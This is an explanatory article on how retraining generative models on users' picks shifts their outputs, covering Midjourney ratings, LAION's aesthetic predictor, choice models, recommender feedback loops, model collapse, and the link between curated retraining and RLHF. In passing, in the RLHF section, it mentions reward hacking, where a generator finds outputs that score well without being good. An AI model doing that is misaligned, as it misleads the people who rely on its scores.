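# How platforms that train generative models on user choices drift from what their users want

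## How user choices become training data

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or video after training on a large body of existing material. Many services built on such models show a user several outputs for one request and record which ones the user picks. Companies and outside researchers use the picks to train newer models, which then produce the next outputs for users to choose from. This cycle is called a retraining loop, and the selection step is called curation. Curation can be done by users, the company behind the service, or a program that predicts what people like.

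The loop appears to give people more of what they choose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that in an idealised version of the loop, repeated selection pushes the outputs toward whatever users value most and eliminates variety, an outcome known as collapse. Whether users end up better off depends on what a choice records, who else does the selecting, and how much users agree.

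### One round on an image service

Ferbach and colleagues follow a single request through Midjourney, a commercial image generator. A user typed the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom", and Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. The user asked for an enlarged copy of one, which Midjourney calls upscaling. Only the enlarged picture went into JourneyDB, a public dataset.

The *JourneyDB* dataset (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023) comes from a public channel on the chat service Discord, where Midjourney's users typed their prompts and a bot posted the results. The researchers downloaded the channel's history, dropped pictures that users had made from other pictures, and stripped Midjourney's own settings out of the prompts. They ended with 4,692,751 images and 1,730,639 distinct prompts, or about 2.7 images per prompt, so users must often have enlarged several pictures from one grid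 of four or run the same prompt again. Assuming that users pick one winner from each grid is therefore a useful simplification.

Sun and colleagues intended JourneyDB as a test of how well models understand generated images, but developers have also used it to train image generators. *aMUSEd* (2024) describes an open image generator whose smaller version was fine-tuned (trained further) on JourneyDB for 80,000 steps. The *Ovis-U1 Technical Report* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, lists the dataset among the training sources for a model that both interprets and generates images. The clicks of Midjourney's users thus shaped other developers' models. This becomes a feedback loop only if users then select among the later models' images.

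Midjourney collects training data by asking its users to vote. Before releasing version 8, the company invited them, in Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!*, to click the more beautiful of two pictures. It warned that the pictures were not representative of the forthcoming model. It had made them plain, or even bad, on purpose, so that its system could learn what the community wanted. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* announced a third round, which moved from learning what is bad to learning what is good. Midjourney's *High-res rating* then asked for rankings at full resolution to improve versions 8.1 and 8.2. It is less clear whether the company also learns from ordinary upscaling. The AI researcher Jim Fan, whom Willison (2023) quotes, guessed that it did, because the clicks cost almost nothing to collect and would be a waste to ignore. His guess is plausible, but Midjourney's announcements cover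 only the votes.

A program can also do the selecting, on a scale that no group of users could match. LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets, including LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. *LAION-Aesthetics*, by LAION's founder, Schuhmann (2022), describes a small model trained to predict how much people would say they liked an image, from 1 to 10. Schuhmann used it to score the 2.37 billion images that had English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on those. Only 12 million, roughly one in two hundred, scored 6 or higher, and the Alibaba team took its LAION images from that group. Many of the ratings used to train the predictor were of AI-generated pictures, some of them from an early Stable Diffusion, so people's reactions to one generation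 of models helped decide what the next was trained on. However, LAION-5B itself came from a crawl of the web, so the case is better evidence of large-scale curation than of a complete loop.

### The arithmetic of one round

Write r(x) for the reward of an output x: a number saying how much a given person or group values it. Nobody observes rewards directly. What a platform observes is choices, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a person compares x₁ with x₂, then

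P(x₁ wins) = exp r(x₁) / [exp r(x₁) + exp r(x₂)]

where exp r means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Equal rewards give a fifty-fifty choice. An advantage of 1 wins about 73% of the time, and an advantage of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters: add 5 to both rewards and the probabilities stay as they were. It follows that a pick cannot reveal whether the user liked both pictures or disliked both.

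With more than two candidates, the rule has the same form, but the denominator sums over the whole pool. This is the Luce, or Plackett–Luce, rule, and the number of candidates is the pool size K, which is 4 on Midjourney's grid. The rule assumes that the odds between any two candidates do not depend on what else is in the pool, which is doubtful when three of the four pictures are nearly the same. Some papers add a choice sharpness τ. For instance, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) multiplies every reward by τ before applying the rule. When τ is near 0, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the candidate with the highest reward. When a formula omits τ, its value is 1.

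A reward model takes an output and returns an estimated reward. Its developers adjust it until the choice probabilities it implies fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on more than a million image comparisons. The data included 331,955 Midjourney images from Discord, with users' own picks as labels.

What does one round of selection do to the mix of outputs? Let p(x) be the share of output x in what the model produces. The platform draws K candidates at random from the model, and a user picks one. Any of the K places could hold x, each with probability p(x), and x must then beat the other K − 1 candidates. The share of x among the picks is therefore p(x) times

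H(x) = average of K · exp r(x) / [exp r(x) + S]

where S is the sum of exp r over the K − 1 rivals, and the average runs over all the rivals that the model might produce. H is the curation weight, the factor by which one round of selection multiplies the share of x. It always lies between 0 and K, and its average over the model's outputs is 1, so that whatever one output gains the others lose. As the pool grows very large, H(x) approaches exp r(x) divided by the average of exp r over everything the model makes.

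A larger grid strengthens selection even when users' tastes stay the same. Suppose a model produces two kinds of picture equally often, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. In a grid of K = 2, a better picture is shown beside another of its own kind half the time, and users then pick it 50% of the time. Otherwise it is shown beside a worse picture, and users pick it 73% of the time. That gives H = 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.731) = 1.23, so the better kind makes up 50% of the output but 62% of the picks. Its share of the picks rises to 68% with K = 4 and approaches 73% as K grows without limit.

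The next model seldom trains on picks alone. Developers mix in reference data, which comes from outside the loop and is usually the work of people. The reference share α is the fraction of each training round that such data makes up. If p_ref describes the reference data and pₜ the model after t rounds, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · H(x)

In this equation, the model trains only on data that passed through selection when α = 0, and users' choices have no effect when α = 1. Ferbach and colleagues write the same mixture with λ, where α = 1/(1 + λ), and Wei and colleagues write it with η, where α = 1 − η. The equation also assumes that each new model reproduces the proportions of its training data without error, which no real system does.

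Developers can also use the same choices less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard steps. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, have it produce competing answers for people to compare, and train a reward model on the comparisons. Then they adjust the generator so that its outputs score highly, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they move apart. The optimal generator gives each output its original probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the output's reward, and rescaled so that the total is 1. A large β keeps the generator close to its start, and a small one lets the reward change it more. Ferbach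 and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. Without it, a generator can find outputs that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking, or it can lose abilities it had before. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, and in one variant the researchers kept collecting picks and retraining the reward model as the generator changed. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same method for image generators. Retraining directly on chosen pictures needs no reward model and never uses the rejected pictures. It also has no penalty, so the reference data has to limit how far the model moves.

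### Where platform and users part

The equation does not guarantee that r matches what users want. A platform can drift from their wishes because the recorded signal measures those wishes poorly, because the platform selects for its own aims, or because a single signal stands for people who disagree. A system can have all three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

According to Midjourney's help page *Upscalers*, the buttons under its picture grid once enlarged a picture, using computing time from the user's subscription. Since version 5, they only separate the picture from the grid and use none of that time. Pressing one is therefore stronger evidence of liking in the older data than in the newer. The page also recommends one of the current upscalers for repairing awkward hands and odd faces, so some users will enlarge a picture because something is wrong with it. Rating parties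 avoid this ambiguity, but users there choose only which picture is more beautiful, and someone who needs a clear diagram or a faithful likeness may want something else. In both cases, users can choose only from the pictures shown, so the one they pick may still be poor.

The ratings behind LAION's predictor have a similar weakness. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced about 60% of the rated images to an online photography contest, whose members voted on how good a photograph was for a set theme. Themes with a dark mood, such as fear, drew lower votes. Schuhmann's training data treated these votes as ratings of how much people liked an image, so a model trained on them can give a good picture a low score because its subject is grim.

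A platform's own aims in selecting outputs need not be financial, although a company has obvious reasons to favour outputs that are cheap to make or that keep people subscribed. In LAION's case, the aim was to match Schuhmann's idea of a good picture. He tried several designs for the predictor and kept a simpler one because he thought its ranking of the images looked best, even though some of the others matched the raters' scores slightly better. Taylor and colleagues found that he chose the balance between the three collections of ratings in the same way. He was open about this and invited others to improve on the work. The resulting predictor went on to filter the training data of widely used models.

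Disagreement among users is the hardest of the three to see in the data because the usual methods remove it early. The contest photographs had about 210 votes each, enough to show which ones divided people, and these tended to be unconventional, according to the paper that introduced them. But the predictor was trained on average scores, so a photograph that half the voters scored 10 and half scored 1 had the same training score as one that everybody found middling. Most of the AI-generated pictures had only one rating, so their data contained hardly any disagreement to begin with, and fifty volunteers supplied 87% of all the ratings. Ma and colleagues collected between 9 and 19 judgements for each pair of images outside the Midjourney portion, but trained their reward model only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter is sensible if disagreement is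 error, but if it reflects differences in taste, the filter discards the pairs that would show them.

Taylor and colleagues also ran the finished predictor over a collection of about 81,000 works of art. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso. None of the nearly 5,000 abstract paintings reached that score. The audit cannot separate the effect of averaging over people who disagree from the effect of training on contest photographs, which would favour realism anyway. It does show that a single score treated as a measure of general quality can reflect a narrow taste.

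Midjourney has acknowledged that its model fills in whatever a prompt leaves open with preferences that generally reflect the combined tastes and biases of its community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Midjourney's *Personalization* describes the company's response, which was to let users rank pairs of images and then request pictures fitted to their own rankings. In the form introduced for version 6, users who had not ranked enough pairs or did not add the right setting to their prompt still received images that reflected the community's taste.

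### Two groups and three kinds of picture

A small example makes it possible to compute what the loop does when users differ. A model produces three kinds of picture, A, B and C, each making up a third of its output. Its users fall into two groups with these rewards:

| Kind of picture | Starting share | Reward for group 1 (70% of users) | Reward for group 2 (30% of users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2 | 0 |
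| B | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

A could be photographic realism, B abstraction, and C a loose, painterly style that no one minds but that isn't anyone's favourite. In each round, the platform shows K pictures to randomly drawn users, and each user picks one by the Luce rule, using their own group's rewards. When the choice is between A and B, members of group 1 pick A and members of group 2 pick B 88% of the time. When the choice is between C and their favourite, members of both groups pick their favourite 73% of the time.

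These users are heterogeneous, meaning that their rewards for the same output differ in a lasting way. When a member of group 1 occasionally picks B, that is random variation, which the choice rule already allows for, rather than heterogeneity. A platform that records picks without recording who made them can fit only a pooled reward model, which has one set of scores for A, B and C for both groups. Real users may also come to like what they are shown, which is called preference drift, but the example leaves this out by keeping the rewards in the table fixed.

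At the start, a random picture is worth 1 on average to a member of either group, so the loop causes any later gap between the two averages. Comparing those averages assumes that a point of reward counts the same for everyone. The example stipulates this, and no record of choices could establish it, since choices show only how one person ranks one picture against another.

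## Before 2024: recommender systems and models trained on their own unselected output

Before 2024, researchers studied the two halves of the retraining loop separately. Some studied recommender systems, which rank existing videos, articles or products for each user and learn from clicks. Their models included users' choices, but the system did not generate the items. Others studied generative models trained on their own outputs, with no users choosing among those outputs.

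### How a ranking changes the clicks it learns from

People can click only what they see, and they mostly click what is near the top of a list. A recommender that treats clicks as a record of taste therefore learns partly from its own earlier rankings. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the effect of this over time on 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user weighted an item's apparent value by its position, so the tenth item had to look more than six times as valuable as the first to be clicked instead. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users' behaviour became slightly more alike and then recovered. When they retrained after every round, users' behaviour became more alike than it would have under perfect recommendations, without a matching gain in value to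 them. The users who got the least value were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbour.

Tastes can also move. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, built a formal model of preference drift. Write μ for a user's current interest in an item, positive if the user likes it and negative if not. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability

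P(click) = 1 / [1 + exp(−μ)]

This is the Bradley–Terry rule for a choice between the item and an alternative with reward 0. A click raises μ by a small step δ and no click lowers it by δ, so the average change per showing is δ × (2 · P(click) − 1). At μ = 0.5, the user clicks 62% of the time, and interest rises by about a quarter of a step on average. At μ = 2, the user clicks 88% of the time, and the average rise is about three quarters of a step. When μ is below zero, interest falls on average. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under conditions like these, interest in an item that the system never stops showing moves up or down without limit.

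They then simulated 5,000 rounds in which the system showed the user five items from a catalogue of 100. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to about five items, and so did the user's strongest interests. The fifth, which picked items at random, also changed the user's interests, but far more slowly. The set-up weakens this result because the researchers drew δ at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so a click reduced interest for about half of the items. The formula pulls interest in those items back toward zero, although the paper describes interest in every item as running away.

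Showing a small share of items at random made the drift worse for a recommender that already knew the user's interests exactly, because it helped the system discover the items that reinforced themselves fastest. Showing more items at random slowed the drift. The most reliable protection was a steady supply of new items combined with continued exploration, so that no single item came up too often. A generative model can make endless new pictures, but an "item" in the recommender model can also be a whole category, so new pictures in the same style can still repeat the same item.

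Evidence from real people was mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that both the films recommended and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. They also cite a Facebook study in which users' own choices limited what they saw more than the algorithm did. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) reviews a clearer demonstration, the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical set-ups, and a song's quality predicted its success poorly. Ranking can thus make clicks a poor guide to what people like, even without retraining a model.

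### More engagement, less benefit

Suppose that a platform wants only to make its users happy, and measures happiness by how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed that it can still make them worse off. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

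- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- W is what the user could gain elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side wants to continue.
- m is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness", as with potato chips.

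The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another m/(1 − m) items, which bring no value and cost W each. It follows that

session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

and the user visits only if the expected net benefit is not negative.

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and m = 0, the user looks at 10 items and gains 5. If the platform makes its content more moreish and m rises to 0.8, the user looks at 14 items and gains only 1. At m = 5/6, the session reaches 15 items and the gain is zero. Beyond that point the user stops coming, so engagement rises with m and then drops to zero. But the platform could also have reached 14 items by making its content interesting for longer, with m still at 0 and q at about 0.93, and the user would then have gained 7. The platform can't tell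 these two cases apart by session length, and return visits help little, because in the model a user who gains 1 comes back just as one who gains 7 does.

Not every increase in moreishness is harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if more compelling items are also better, engagement and benefit can rise together at first and diverge later. How often real platforms reach the harmful range is an empirical question. Lerman gives a reason to expect this: quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, so a system that learns to predict behaviour will mostly learn the quick reactions.

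### When badly served users leave

In these models, dissatisfied users either stay or leave without affecting anyone else. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled how departures affect other users. In their setup, a company trains a model to minimize average error over its current users, and users with high errors are more likely to leave. The company then retrains on data from those who remain, plus newcomers. When a group loses users, the next model fits that group's needs less well because fewer of its members are in the data.

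In one of their examples, which is simple enough to compute by hand, a service has a single setting. Majority users want it at +1 and minority users want it at −1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and the value they want, and the fraction of users who stay is exp(−loss). The average loss is lowest when the setting equals the average of the values users want. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 majority and 400 minority users join at the start and again before each later round.

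In round 1, the best setting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20. The majority's loss is 0.8² = 0.64, so 53% of them stay. The minority's loss is 1.2² = 1.44, so 24% stay. After the newcomers join, round 2 begins with 316 + 600 = 916 majority users and 95 + 400 = 495 minority users, and the company retrains.

| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share | Setting | Majority who stay | Minority who stay |
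|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0.20 | 53% | 24% |
| 2 | 916 | 495 | 35% | 0.30 | 61% | 19% |
| 3 | 1,160 | 492 | 30% | 0.40 | 70% | 14% |
| 4 | 1,414 | 468 | 25% | 0.50 | 78% | 10% |

The minority still makes up 40% of newcomers in round 4, but only a quarter of the data. The average loss over current users falls every round, so a company that tracks only this number would conclude that its product is improving. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that equal groups are also at risk. In this example, a setting of 0 treats both groups alike, but any small imbalance grows until the setting suits only one group. If the loss is the distance instead of its square, the best setting jumps all the way to what the larger group wants as soon as the groups differ in size.

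Their remedy was to train on the worst-served users. The method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it. It requires no information about who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on group size. To test it, the researchers built ten autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in different proportions. They collected 1,000 responses from paid online workers, each of whom retyped tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one system, rated it, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then fed the answers into the retention rule. With the new method, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority dialect. But the workers were copying assigned tweets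 and only said whether they would stay, and the researchers simulated the rounds of leaving and retraining. Random errors and deliberate sabotage also produce high losses, so the method can mistake them for a neglected minority, which is a problem for any platform learning from clicks.

Later work found other ways for the gap to grow. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) derived conditions under which the gap widens faster when the model's decisions also change the people in each group. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found in simulations that repeated recommendation amplified existing bias more for women, the minority in the data, than for men.

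### Training on output that nobody selected

Researchers on generative models worried instead that the web was filling with generated text and images, and that later models would train on them. With no selection, every output has a curation weight H of 1. If there is also no reference data, the equation for one round reduces to pₜ₊₁ = pₜ, so the model never changes. Any damage must therefore come from copying errors, which the equation leaves out.

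*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) identified three sources of error. The sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. If an output makes up 1% of what a model produces and the next model trains on 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of the samples contains it. A model that copies its data faithfully will then never produce it again. Rare outputs disappear first, and eventually only one output remains. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so A, B and C in the earlier example would each have a one-in-three chance, whatever users thought of them.

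The researchers proved a similar result for the bell-shaped normal distribution. If each round fits a new normal distribution to samples from the last one, the spread shrinks to zero with probability 1. The theorem does not cover how quickly this happens. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) later found that it takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round, so collapse from this cause alone would be very slow with a large dataset.

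Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had the fine-tuned model rewrite the dataset in blocks, fine-tuned the next model on the rewritten version, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, performance fell, although the later models still learned part of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

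*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of training successive image generators. In the first, each model trained only on earlier models' images. Quality and variety both declined within a few generations, and faint cross-hatching on generated faces became more visible. In the second, each model's training data also included the same set of real images, which delayed the decline but did not stop it. In the third, each model's training data included new real images, and with enough of them neither quality nor variety fell.

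They also varied a setting that makes a generator produce more typical, better-looking images and fewer unusual ones. Without it, generated handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation. The setting kept the digits legible, but variety disappeared faster, until there was hardly more than one version of each digit. For a normal distribution, if the setting cuts the variance to 70% of its previous value in each round, only about 17% of the original variance is left, on average, after five rounds.

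### How much real data is enough

Reference data helps because it pulls each new model back toward the original. In a simple version of the argument, if each round adds an error of at most e and a fraction α of the training data is fresh reference data, the total error never exceeds e/α. That is ten times e when α is 0.1, and there is no limit when α is 0. Bertrand and colleagues proved more generally in 2023 that a model that starts near the best its design allows will stay near it if enough of the data is real. According to Ferbach and colleagues, this proof covered only loops with at most a third of generated data, so α had to be about two thirds or more. They later extended it to any share, provided the best available model comes close enough to the real data.

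This seems to conflict with the experimental finding that a fixed set of real images only delays decline, but the theorem covers a different training method. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) explains that Alemohammad and colleagues trained every model from scratch, whereas Bertrand and colleagues studied repeated fine-tuning. Also, a fixed set can pull a model back only toward that set, including any gaps in it.

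*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) was more pessimistic about the effect of fresh data. Over 50 generations of a language model, variety fell by about 36% with little or no fresh data, and fell more slowly when more was added. The paper predicts that variety would eventually reach zero in every case. The fact that variety was still falling after 50 generations does not establish this, and the bound above suggests that the decline would level off if the error added in each round stayed small.

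Most of these experiments discarded earlier generated data at each step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (April 2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that data on the web accumulates instead. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. The error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

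Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. Performance still declined, though more slowly. They proved why in a simplified linear model. If new data replaces old data, every round adds one unit of error, for a total of ten units after ten rounds. In the control, round i adds 1/i units, which comes to 2.9 units after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit. If data accumulates, round i adds only 1/i² units, so the total is 1.5 units after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

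After ten rounds of accumulation, the original data is only a tenth of the training set, and its share keeps shrinking toward zero. In this setting, keeping the original data matters more than keeping its share high. The result is weaker than "avoids" in the paper's abstract suggests. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided when error stays bounded, but a model can still lose variety while its error is bounded. When they repeated the test on an image generator trained on celebrity faces, error kept rising slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

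At the start of 2024, researchers thus thought collapse depended on how much real data remained, a view the accumulation result had refined. Nobody had yet modelled the people who select outputs, though Alemohammad and colleagues had come closest. They treated picking out good images by hand as another way to trade variety for quality, and compared the effect in a footnote to recommenders that maximise clicks. But selection in their setting only made outputs more typical. The setting included no people with tastes of their own, so it could not show what happens when users prefer something unusual or disagree with each other.

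## 2024: selection by users maximises their reward and removes variety

Ferbach and colleagues included the users that earlier work had left out. In their setup, users with one fixed set of tastes pick from the outputs in every round, and the next model trains on the picks. The researchers assumed unlimited samples and a model that can copy any distribution exactly. This rules out the copying errors behind the earlier collapse results, so any change in the outputs comes from selection alone.

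Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues had a practical reason to bring in selection. In their slides, *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data*, they conclude from the earlier work that a retraining loop with enough real data does not collapse, but that it needs curation to improve.

### From picks to the next model

The update from one model to the next depends on the curation weight H and on how the next model learns. Developers usually train a generator by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it to maximise the average log-probability it gives to the training data. If the picks follow a distribution q, the average log-probability under a model p is below the maximum by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which is zero only when p equals q. A model that can represent any distribution therefore learns to produce outputs in the same proportions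 as the picks.

The share of x among the picks is its share in the current model times its curation weight, so without reference data one round gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x)

The limit for a large pool appears after dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in H by K. With S again the sum of exp r over the K − 1 rivals, this gives

H(x) = average of exp r(x) / [exp r(x)/K + S/K]

As K grows, exp r(x)/K shrinks to nothing. By the law of large numbers, S/K approaches the average of exp r over everything the model produces. With Mₜ for that average, the update becomes

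pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp r(x) / Mₜ

In words, one round multiplies each share by e to its reward, and dividing by Mₜ brings the total back to 1.

Suppose group 1 from the earlier example makes up all the users, so A has reward 2, C has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. All three kinds start with equal shares, so after one round A has 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%, of the output. The table shows three rounds of the loop with a very large pool and no reference data. Its last two columns describe the spread of exp r, which determines how fast the loop improves.

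| Rounds completed | A | C | B | Average of exp r | Variance of exp r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.70 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 5.67 | 6.06 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 6.74 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 7.15 | 1.07 |

Smaller pools produce the same result over more rounds. With Midjourney's grid of four, the shares after the first round are 57.0% for A, 29.8% for C and 13.2% for B. With pairs, A reaches only 46.9% in the first round and takes seven rounds to pass 95%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same selection rule and proves that the divergence from the large-pool result shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the pool size.

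Because H never exceeds K, a small pool also limits how quickly the mix can change. With a grid of four, no output can more than quadruple its share in a round. However much users love a picture, if it starts at one in a million, it needs at least ten rounds to make up most of the output.

### A penalty that weakens with every round

Applying the large-pool update t times multiplies each starting share by exp r(x) t times over:

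pₜ(x) = p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)) / Z

where Z rescales the total to 1. The optimal generator in RLHF has the form p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two expressions are identical when β = 1/t.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that this form is optimal. Call it p\*. For any other generator q,

(average of r under q) − β · KL(q, p₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(q, p\*)

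The left side is the objective that RLHF is designed to maximise. On the right, the first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only if q equals p\*.

So three rounds of retraining on picks have the same effect as one RLHF run with β = 1/3, and ten rounds have the effect of β = 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues call the match surprising, because training on the chosen pictures is a different procedure from maximising a reward under a penalty. A company that uses RLHF decides how far its model may move from its starting point, but in the retraining loop that distance grows with every new version, even if nobody at the company computes a reward or keeps the rejected pictures.

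An explicit penalty on distance from a reference model does not prevent this if the reference is reset to the newest model each round. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of repeated training for language models whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Each round multiplies each answer's share by exp(r/β) again, where r is the answer's reward and β the strength of the penalty, so t rounds have the same effect as a single run with penalty β/t.

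Laboratories were already running such loops with a reward model in place of the users. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's researchers trained their chat model. They sampled several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on those that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. They used only this method until their fourth version, then combined it with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In later rounds they also reused the top answers from all earlier rounds. Always keeping the highest-scoring answer is the extreme case of the choice rule, with τ infinitely large.

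The match with RLHF is exact only for very large pools. In the example, A is one point of reward ahead of C, and C is one point ahead of B, so the formula predicts that each round multiplies the ratios of A to C and C to B by 2.72. With a grid of four, a round multiplies them by 1.91 and 2.26 respectively, and no single value of β reproduces both numbers. For a service like Midjourney, "t rounds equal β = 1/t" describes the direction of the drift well but overstates its speed.

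### Improvement uses up variety

The central result concerns the average of exp r, which Ferbach and colleagues use as their measure of how well the model serves its users. Let Vₜ be the variance of exp r over the model's outputs, and let r\* be the highest reward that the starting model can reach. Then

Mₜ₊₁ ≥ Mₜ + [(K − 1)/K] · Vₜ / exp r\*

The improvement in each round is thus at least proportional to the variance. The reason lies in what happens within a single pool. A user who picked at random would get the plain average of the pool's exp r values. A user who follows the Luce rule does better than that, by

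[sum of (exp rᵢ − exp rⱼ)² over all pairs of candidates] / [K · sum of exp r over the pool]

If all the candidates are equally good, every difference is zero and the user's choice adds nothing. If they differ widely, the choice adds a lot. The average squared difference between two random outputs is 2Vₜ, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs in the pool, and the sum in the denominator is at most K · exp r\*. Putting these together gives the inequality. (The printed proof has the inequality signs reversed at this step, but the argument holds.)

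For a very large pool, the improvement is exactly Vₜ / Mₜ. In the example, the first round adds 7.29/3.70 = 1.97, which takes the average from 3.70 to 5.67. The third adds only 2.79/6.74 = 0.41. The inequality gives a lower limit of 0.99 for the first round, about half of the real gain. *Llama 2* uses the same idea informally, treating the gap between the best and the median of several answers as the potential gain from selection. The pattern resembles Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, with exp r in the place of fitness. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) states the theorem as the claim that a species' mean fitness does not fall as it evolves.

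Selecting the better outputs removes the differences that selection relies on. The average of exp r cannot exceed exp r\*, so the total improvement over all rounds is limited. Since every bit of variance produces some improvement, the variances of all the rounds must also have a finite sum, so the variance tends to zero. In the example, the average can rise by 3.69 in total, with 53% of that rise coming in the first round and 94% in the first three.

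The loop removes variety in reward but can leave some variety in the outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the starting model gives some probability to outputs with reward exactly r\*, the loop ends with only those outputs, in the same proportions relative to one another as at the start. If group 1 liked a fourth kind of picture just as much as A, both would survive. This result assumes unlimited samples. With limited samples, the random losses that Shumailov and colleagues described would slowly remove one of the two kinds.

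Even a slight preference among users can eliminate a whole kind of picture. Suppose the fourth kind had reward 1.9 instead of 2. Users would pick A over it only 52.5% of the time, but with large pools the ratio of A to the fourth kind would grow by a factor of e^0.1 each round, or about 150 over 50 rounds.

The claim in the paper's title, that such models "provably optimize human preferences", should therefore be read narrowly. The reward r(x) is assigned to each picture separately, and nothing in the model rewards variety. Members of group 1 pick C over A 27% of the time. A model that makes almost only A serves these users well if those picks are mistakes. But if the picks reflect a different mood or task, the users lose something on those occasions, even though the average reward goes up.

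### Nothing better than the best at the start

The update multiplies each output's existing share, so an output that starts at zero stays at zero. The loop can therefore bring the model up to the best output it could already produce, but no further. For example, if an image generator never draws a convincing hand, users' choices among its pictures cannot teach it to draw one.

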